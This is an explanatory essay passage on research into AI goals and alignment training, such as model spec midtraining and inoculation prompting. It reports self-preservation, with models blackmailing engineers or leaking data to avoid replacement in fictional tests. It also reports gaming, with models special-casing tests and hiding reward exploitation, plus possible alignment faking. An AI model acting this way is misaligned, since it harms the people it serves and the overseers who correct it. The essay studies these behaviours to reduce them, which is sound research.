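Experimenters can change how much a rat values a food. The nearest equivalent for a language model is a new instruction, which changes what counts as success without any retraining. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) gave five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model the same questions under two instructions, one to give the usual answer and the other to give an incorrect option, the opposite sentiment or twice the correct number. When a model answered a question correctly under the usual instruction, they counted a failure if it gave the same answer under the other one.

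| Model size, in billions of parameters | School reading questions: correct / failures | Positive or negative texts: correct / failures | Arithmetic problems: correct / failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70% / 96% | 88% / 96% | 9% / 61% |
| 4 | 91% / 81% | 90% / 29% | 48% / 20% |
| 9 | 93% / 25% | 89% / 20% | 78% / 5% |
| 27 | 95% / 4% | 90% / 3% | 97% / 18% |

The smallest model classified texts almost as well as the largest, but almost never reversed its answer on request. Its usual score alone would have suggested that it understood the task. The larger models mostly followed the instruction. The exception is the arithmetic set in the table, where the largest model solved the most problems but gave the undoubled answer more often than the 9-billion-parameter model did.

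A low failure rate is weaker evidence than a high one. In the arithmetic test, answers that were neither the correct number nor its double didn't count as failures, so a low rate could reflect confusion rather than obedience. Wording also mattered a great deal. When the 9-billion-parameter model classified financial news, it failed 57% of the time on average, but the spread across the three wordings implies a failure rate below 7% for one and above 80% for another. A model that reverses its answers for one phrasing and not for another may be responding to particular words rather than to the objective they express.

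The models also had to answer immediately, and reasoning first seems to help. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) has 1,012 questions with instructions that conflict with habits learned in ordinary training, such as writing code without comments. On the English questions that asked for deliberately wrong answers, Qwen3-235B scored 58% in a version that reasons before answering and 22% in one that doesn't. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 94%, while DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0%. Some of these failures may come from a competing goal of telling the truth. A model that refuses to give a false answer and explains why hasn't merely repeated a procedure, so interpreting a score requires reading the answers.

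### Looking inside the network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined an agent from the experiments in which cheese was always near the top right corner during training. They found 11 channels, each a grid of numbers inside the network, that tracked the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used this information, they raised the number at one point in a channel. This could often send the agent to a part of the maze with no cheese.

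The intervention makes this much stronger evidence than a correlation would be, because a network can contain information that plays no part in its decisions. However, the control was only partial, and the cheese was only one of the things that attracted the agent. It went to the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others, depending on the layout. An observer who saw it run past the cheese might have wrongly concluded that it had learned nothing about cheese.

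Other networks contain models of their situation or plans for changing it. Richens and Everitt discuss a language model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even for positions that couldn't arise in a real game. This is evidence that the network has a model of the board, but not that it has the goal of winning.

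A network may develop an internal model through model-free reinforcement learning, in which nobody builds in a model for planning, although Lange and Kording cite this method as an example of how adaptive behaviour can arise without an explicit one. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They found that the network represented the moves it was going to make and where it would push the boxes, and they changed its behaviour by altering these representations.

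Finding a goal in a language model is harder, because nobody knows in advance what to look for. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, using methods that included examining the network's internal features and searching its training data. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The exercise shows that access to a model's internals and training data can help, but the teams knew there was something to find, and the training documents described the flaws.

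### Whether a goal has to be represented

The philosopher Daniel Dennett would not have required this internal evidence. In *True Believers* (1981), he argued that a system has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing them to it and assuming it acts rationally. He called this way of predicting the *intentional stance*. Brown and Young's maze agents meet this standard quite well, since their preferences predicted most of their other choices.

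Dennett accepted that we could attribute a goal to anything, even a lectern, which could be said to want to stay where it is and to believe that it is in the best possible place. He argued that this attribution tells us nothing we couldn't predict without it, and the same is true of the rock in the pipe. On this view, a goal has to predict behaviour in new situations to count for much, so the desk-seeker and the Dana-seeker aren't the same just because they behaved alike in training.

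Fodor and others held that a system has a goal only if an internal representation of that goal helps produce its behaviour. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives the best-known argument that a system's internal workings matter. Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table filled in by its programmers. Its behaviour would be as predictable as an intelligent person's, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. Dennett replied that such a table would be far too large to exist, so any real system that behaved this well would have to work in some other way.

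That reply is convincing for conversation but not for delivering parcels. An office with ten desks and two corridors has so few situations that a designer could store a route for each, and the robot would then reach Dana wherever she sat. By Dennett's standard, the robot seeks Dana as long as it stays in that office, but by Fodor's it has no such goal. The stored routes would be useless if the company moved to another building, and someone who looked inside the robot could warn the manager of this before the move.

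## Training language models on reasons as well as behaviour

The office manager trained the delivery robot with examples and rewards. Developers of language models can also write down why they want a task done and train the model on that explanation. If a model has already read that Dana's team must sign the papers before a courier leaves at noon, it may learn something different from a thousand deliveries to Dana at desk 4 than a model that has read nothing about the papers.

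Several experiments from 2026 test the hypothesis that stated reasons can settle how a model should behave in situations its training examples don't cover. When two goals are equally rewarded, training can favour the one the learner already leans towards, and stated reasons could create that leaning. The experiments show that written reasons can change what a model learns from identical examples, sometimes by a lot. The experiments are weaker evidence that the model has learned the purpose of the task, because later training often undoes the effect and models can state reasons that they don't act on.

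### Documents before demonstrations

Developers first train a language model to predict text in a huge collection of documents, a stage called *pretraining*. They then *fine-tune* it on conversations that demonstrate how it should respond. Some developers also write a *Model Spec*, a document that sets out how the model should behave and sometimes why. Anthropic calls its version a constitution. The standard way to teach a Model Spec is to fine-tune the model on conversations that follow it.

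In May 2026, Li and colleagues proposed an extra stage called *model spec midtraining*. The whole process has four steps:

1. Developers write a Model Spec that gives reasons for the behaviour they want.
2. A language model writes a large and varied set of documents that discuss it.
3. The pretrained model learns to predict the text of those documents.
4. Developers fine-tune it on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour.

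The experiment with cheese preferences used two copies of Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same chats about cheese. On subjects the chats didn't cover, the copy trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability preferred cheaper art, clothes and transport. The copy trained on documents that explained them by a liking for American things took more pro-American positions on economics and culture.

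Perhaps the documents alone produced these values. To check, Li and colleagues gave some models the documents and general fine-tuning but no chats about cheese, and these models showed the values less strongly. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* reports an attempt to repeat the experiment with six models. If the documents change what a model learns from the chats, then this quantity should be positive:

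(documents and chats − chats only) − (documents only − neither).

Each term measures how strongly a model with that training expresses the value. Of the twelve results, from six models and two values, six were clearly positive, one was barely positive, and five were too close to zero to tell. Llama showed the effect for American things but not for affordable ones. The attempt used only one training run per condition, and some of the original data and scoring code weren't available. Still, the effect looks small and unreliable in models of this size.

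Li and colleagues also tested models for *agentic misalignment*, in a setting closer to real use. A model handles email for a company and discovers that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data. The Model Spec for this experiment explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. The fine-tuning conversations were single exchanges in an ordinary chat and did not resemble the email task.

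| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations that include the model's reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then the same conversations | 5% | 7% |

This result has held up better than the one about cheese. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* reports new measurements of the trained models that Li and colleagues released. Qwen2.5 trained with the documents took harmful actions 3% of the time, compared with 48% without them. For Qwen3, the figures were 11% and 14%, so the documents added little to the effect of training on the conversations.

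The documents also matter less when there are more conversations. Li and colleagues varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents the same. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many conversations to do equally well. But with 80,000 conversations, the version of Qwen3 trained only on conversations with reasoning caught up with the version that also had the documents, and both almost never took a harmful action. Documents may just be an efficient way to teach what enough demonstrations would also teach. Li and colleagues point out that the test may also have become too easy to show a remaining difference.

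### Rules, reasons and more rules

Developers disagree about how much a Model Spec should explain. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a document with both background values and explicit rules, while Anthropic's constitution relies more on values and judgement. A model could use reasons to settle cases that no rule mentions. But values can be so vague that they permit almost anything, and a longer list of rules would cover more cases.

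Li and colleagues compared three Model Specs with the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added subrules until it was as long as the version with reasons. They used the same amount of training text for all three. Adding either reasons or subrules reduced harmful actions compared with the rules alone, so reasons aren't the only addition that helps.

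Reasons did have an advantage against one kind of failure, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify doing harm.

| Model | Rules only | Rules and subrules | Rules and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% | 2% | 0% |

The reason for a rule shows which readings would defeat its point. A robot told never to hand the papers to a visitor might take the rule literally and leave them on a visitor's chair. If it also knows that the papers are confidential, it has grounds to reject that reading.

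*It's Just a Small Weapon* describes a similar comparison with a less encouraging result. The experimenters wrote three constitutions for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, each with the same five rules. The first gave no reasons, the second said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other rules from a rule about supporting America. The models clearly learned these reasons. When asked to explain a choice, the model trained on the second constitution cited its constitution, and the model trained on the third cited benefits to America.

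The experimenters then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests written as mathematics problems. All three models learned to do this, and by the end they gave harmful answers about equally often. They were also about equally likely to argue that their rules didn't cover the request, and they argued it in much the same way.

But the reason in the third constitution was strange. It said that the model avoids helping with serious harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. Knowing that doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular request is harmful. Each constitution also had only one training run. The experiment shows that a model can learn to cite a reason that doesn't protect its behaviour from an opposing reward, but a better reason might have protected it more.

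### Advice about other people's dilemmas

Claude 4, a family of models that Anthropic released in 2025, sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how Anthropic tried to fix this. They think the main cause was that the safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats and included almost no cases in which the model acted on its own.

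The researchers first trained on situations like the tests. They generated about 10,000 transcripts in which a model has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and kept only those in which the model didn't act unethically. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts reduced its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests only from 22% to 15%, even though every example showed the right action.

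They then generated new responses with an added instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and act openly within established rules. They again kept only the well-behaved responses, and removed the instruction before training. These responses discussed the model's ethics and values more often, instead of just ignoring the temptation. Training on the best set reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. Results were similar when each set contained 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data doesn't explain the improvement.

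This is good evidence that demonstrations of the same choice can teach different things depending on the explanation that comes with them. However, besides changing the explanations, the added instruction may have made the responses more careful in other ways.

Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement from only 3 million tokens of a quite different kind of data (a token is a word or part of a word). In these conversations, the model only advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. In the tests, the model itself faces the dilemma and has tools to act with. A model that had merely memorised how to respond to one kind of test would gain little from such conversations.

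Claude produced the advice by drafting a user's request, revising it, answering it, and rewriting the answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the answers weren't rewritten, but only to 2%, which is within the margin of error, when the requests weren't revised. The quality of the answers evidently matters a great deal, but it's harder to say how much of that quality lies in the reasons, because the rewriting could also change the advice itself.

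The advice had broader benefits than training on situations like the tests. The model that received it did better than the other models on a general assessment of behaviour, even though they had trained on up to 85 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on imitations of the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

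Some of the other improvements had nothing to do with reasons. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to ordinary chat tasks that didn't need tools, and reinforcement learning on these tasks then reduced misbehaviour faster. Variety in the training situations also helps, just as moving Dana around the office would help the delivery robot.

### Correct answers with the wrong reasoning

Reasoning can affect what a model learns even when nobody intends to teach it. In a 2025 experiment, AI safety researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on only honest solutions to programming problems, and it cheated more afterwards. Each problem came with several tests, one of which expected a wrong answer. A solution counted as cheating if it made a special exception to pass a test.

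1. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to make such exceptions. It cheated 28% of the time.
2. They discarded every solution that cheated.
3. They removed the instruction and trained the model on the honest solutions that remained.

On new problems of the same kind, the model then cheated significantly more than before, and nearly as often as a model trained in the ordinary way on only cheating solutions. When the researchers trained a model on honest solutions without changing the prompt, it cheated less.

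The reasoning that came before the code probably explains this. The model mentioned the tests in half of the honest solutions, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noticed that one of them was wrong in 20%. In one case, it considered a workaround for the incorrect tests before writing correct code. Without the instruction, these passages became examples of a model that thinks about passing tests when nobody has asked it to. It is as if the manager had recorded only successful deliveries to Dana, but the driver had kept talking about getting to desk 4 while making them.

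The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on the same solutions, to test whether the cheating came from a hidden trace of GPT-4o-mini that only the same model could pick up. These models also cheated more than after ordinary training, although the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini. The content of the reasoning therefore seems to account for at least part of the result. The researchers tried only one kind of programming task, and they don't think this process explains why leading models cheat.

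Developers can use the same mechanism to reduce bad behaviour by changing which prompt the model sees at each stage.

| Method | Instruction when the model writes its responses | Instruction during training | Later behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2025 experiment | Encourages cheating | None | More cheating |
| Recontextualisation | Discourages misbehaviour | Permits misbehaviour | Less misbehaviour |
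| Inoculation prompting | Often none, and the responses may misbehave | Requests misbehaviour | Less misbehaviour |

*Recontextualisation* reverses the contrast in the 2025 experiment. The model writes its responses under an instruction not to misbehave, then trains on them as if the instruction had permitted misbehaviour, so it learns to behave well even when it has permission not to. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* reports that this kept models from learning several kinds of misbehaviour that the training signal mistakenly rewarded, including flattery and making exceptions for incorrect tests. The method can slow learning. Kutasov and colleagues similarly found that putting an instruction to "stop at nothing" before well-behaved responses in training reduced misbehaviour further.

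*Inoculation prompting* is a method for training on examples that contain bad behaviour. The developer adds an instruction asking for that behaviour during training, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. One instruction in *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) asked for code that works only on the given tests. In four settings, the models picked up less of the unwanted behaviour and lost little of the intended skill. The instruction explains the behaviour in those examples, so training is less likely to make it a general habit. But some of the behaviour may remain. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes versions of GPT-4.1 that were trained on insecure code under an instruction to be malicious and later gave harmful answers under several other instructions, including a harmless one.

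### Whether the model has learned the purpose

The reasons a model writes are also behaviour it has learned to produce. After training on the advice conversations, Claude Sonnet 4 responded to one blackmail scenario by listing five options, rejecting blackmail as a violation of its values, and accepting its replacement. It may have understood why blackmail is wrong, or it may have learned a longer procedure of listing the options, mentioning some values and choosing the most cautious option.

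The procedure would still be useful, because what a model writes can influence what it does next. To distinguish the procedure from understanding, experimenters would need cases in which the reason requires an action the demonstrations never showed, such as giving Dana's papers to a teammate. The spread from advice to action partly meets this need, as does the spread from cheese to art, where it occurs.

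Documents may also work by changing what a model expects an AI to do. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude Sonnet 4 treated the tests as the start of a dramatic story and behaved like the AIs in science fiction. It misbehaved much more often when the AI in one scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on a large set of documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues wanted the stories to show good reasons for acting, but they say any stories about kind, ethical AIs might be enough. A model could learn from such stories that AIs like Claude don't blackmail people, but not learn why they shouldn't.

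The researchers knew that a model might memorise the constitution without adopting it. They reply that the models that recalled it better also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less. This is some evidence of adoption, but the models also differed in how many documents they had trained on, and more documents could improve memory and behaviour separately. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and this difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

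Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, developed tests of whether a model believes a claim or only repeats it. They trained models on documents containing false claims, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F, and then checked whether the models used the claims in related tasks and defended them in an argument. The models often did both. But one model that had learned a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems and then correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text. A model may therefore believe a claim when answering one kind of question but not another.

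Even a belief that passes such tests may not guide what the model learns next. Models that learn to cheat on programming tasks can become dishonest or harmful in other ways, and inoculation prompting can prevent this by describing the cheating as acceptable. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to get the same protection from about 56,000 documents explaining that cheating helps developers find flaws in their tests. The model came to describe cheating favourably and defended this view in debates. Jose and Stastny then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded cheating.

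The documents increased misbehaviour. After learning to cheat, models given the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 1, while models without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Inoculation prompting in the same setting kept misbehaviour close to the level of models that never cheated. When Jose and Stastny instead used documents to link cheating with particular ethical views, the models adopted those views after learning to cheat. They conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, in this case the one between cheating and bad character.

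*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a more successful approach that fits this explanation. It uses an invented word, with no earlier associations to override, for a kind of quarantine. The prompt placed each conversation in quarantine during reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice. Outside quarantine, the models misbehaved about as little as they did after inoculation prompting.

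A model can also learn a rule and endorse it without following it. In the main experiment of *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, models assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world. Some had first been trained on documents about a charter that allocates the work by rules of fairness. In the fine-tuning examples, the crew that the charter favoured was also the cheapest, so a model could match them by following either the charter or cost. In later tests where the charter's crew was not the cheapest, a model trained on the charter documents chose it 90% of the time. Replacing 2% of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured a cheaper crew over the charter's choice reduced this to 13%. Yet in conversation, the two versions of the model showed equal knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about equally.

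This may be less of a failure than it seems, because the 164 changed examples were the only fine-tuning data that distinguished the two motives, and all of them favoured the lower price. A learner trying to work out what its trainers wanted could reasonably conclude that they wanted to save money. The result is still worrying for developers, whose data always contains some mistakes. In the agents that handled email, changing 2% of the examples raised Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions from 6% to 31% with the documents, compared with 65% without them. Models with the documents did better than models without them at every share of changed examples. But at 20%, Qwen2.5 took harmful actions 67% of the time even with the documents, as often as it did with no extra training.

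Later training on other subjects can also weaken the effect. In one experiment, documents about compassion for animals improved a model's moral reasoning more than ordinary fine-tuning did, but this advantage disappeared after 5,000 further examples unrelated to animals.

The charter also allowed a test of rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. A version of GLM-4.5-Air with the documents followed two such rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% without them. The benefit shrank when the documents described these rules but gave no worked examples. This shows that a written description is a poor substitute for examples, but it isn't quite a test of reasons, because a model could not have worked out the exact order of the rules, which concerned matters like which crew had waited longest, from a general idea of fairness.

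Results from the companies' own models are also mixed. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an attempt to use these methods on Gemini 3 Flash. Early versions could list the values in their training documents but did not yet reliably act on them. Training on documents eventually helped on most of the safety tests, but only after many weeks of failed attempts. Training on conversations that demonstrated the values helped more consistently, though it could also teach the wrong lesson. One version, trained on examples in which it sensibly asked for clarification, did so even when asked "What is 1+1?".

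OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports that after further training in reasoning, models trained on stories about well-behaved AIs did not consistently do better in realistic tests than models trained on stories about badly behaved ones. The stories included the AIs' reasons for their choices but didn't discuss the model's own Model Spec, so the study doesn't test Li and colleagues' method. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effect of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but the rewards in that training favoured harmless behaviour. They don't claim that documents would stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating.

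When Li and colleagues presented their method on the forum LessWrong, a reader raised another possibility, that a model that knows it is in training might read the documents as a description of how its developers want it to act, and decide to play along for now. Li and colleagues replied that their method normally comes before fine-tuning, when the model doesn't yet know that it is an assistant. They agreed that a capable model might later work out that some of the documents were artificial, and suggested making them more realistic and varied. But their tests with the email agent used models that had already been fine-tuned as assistants, so their first point doesn't apply to their most impressive results.
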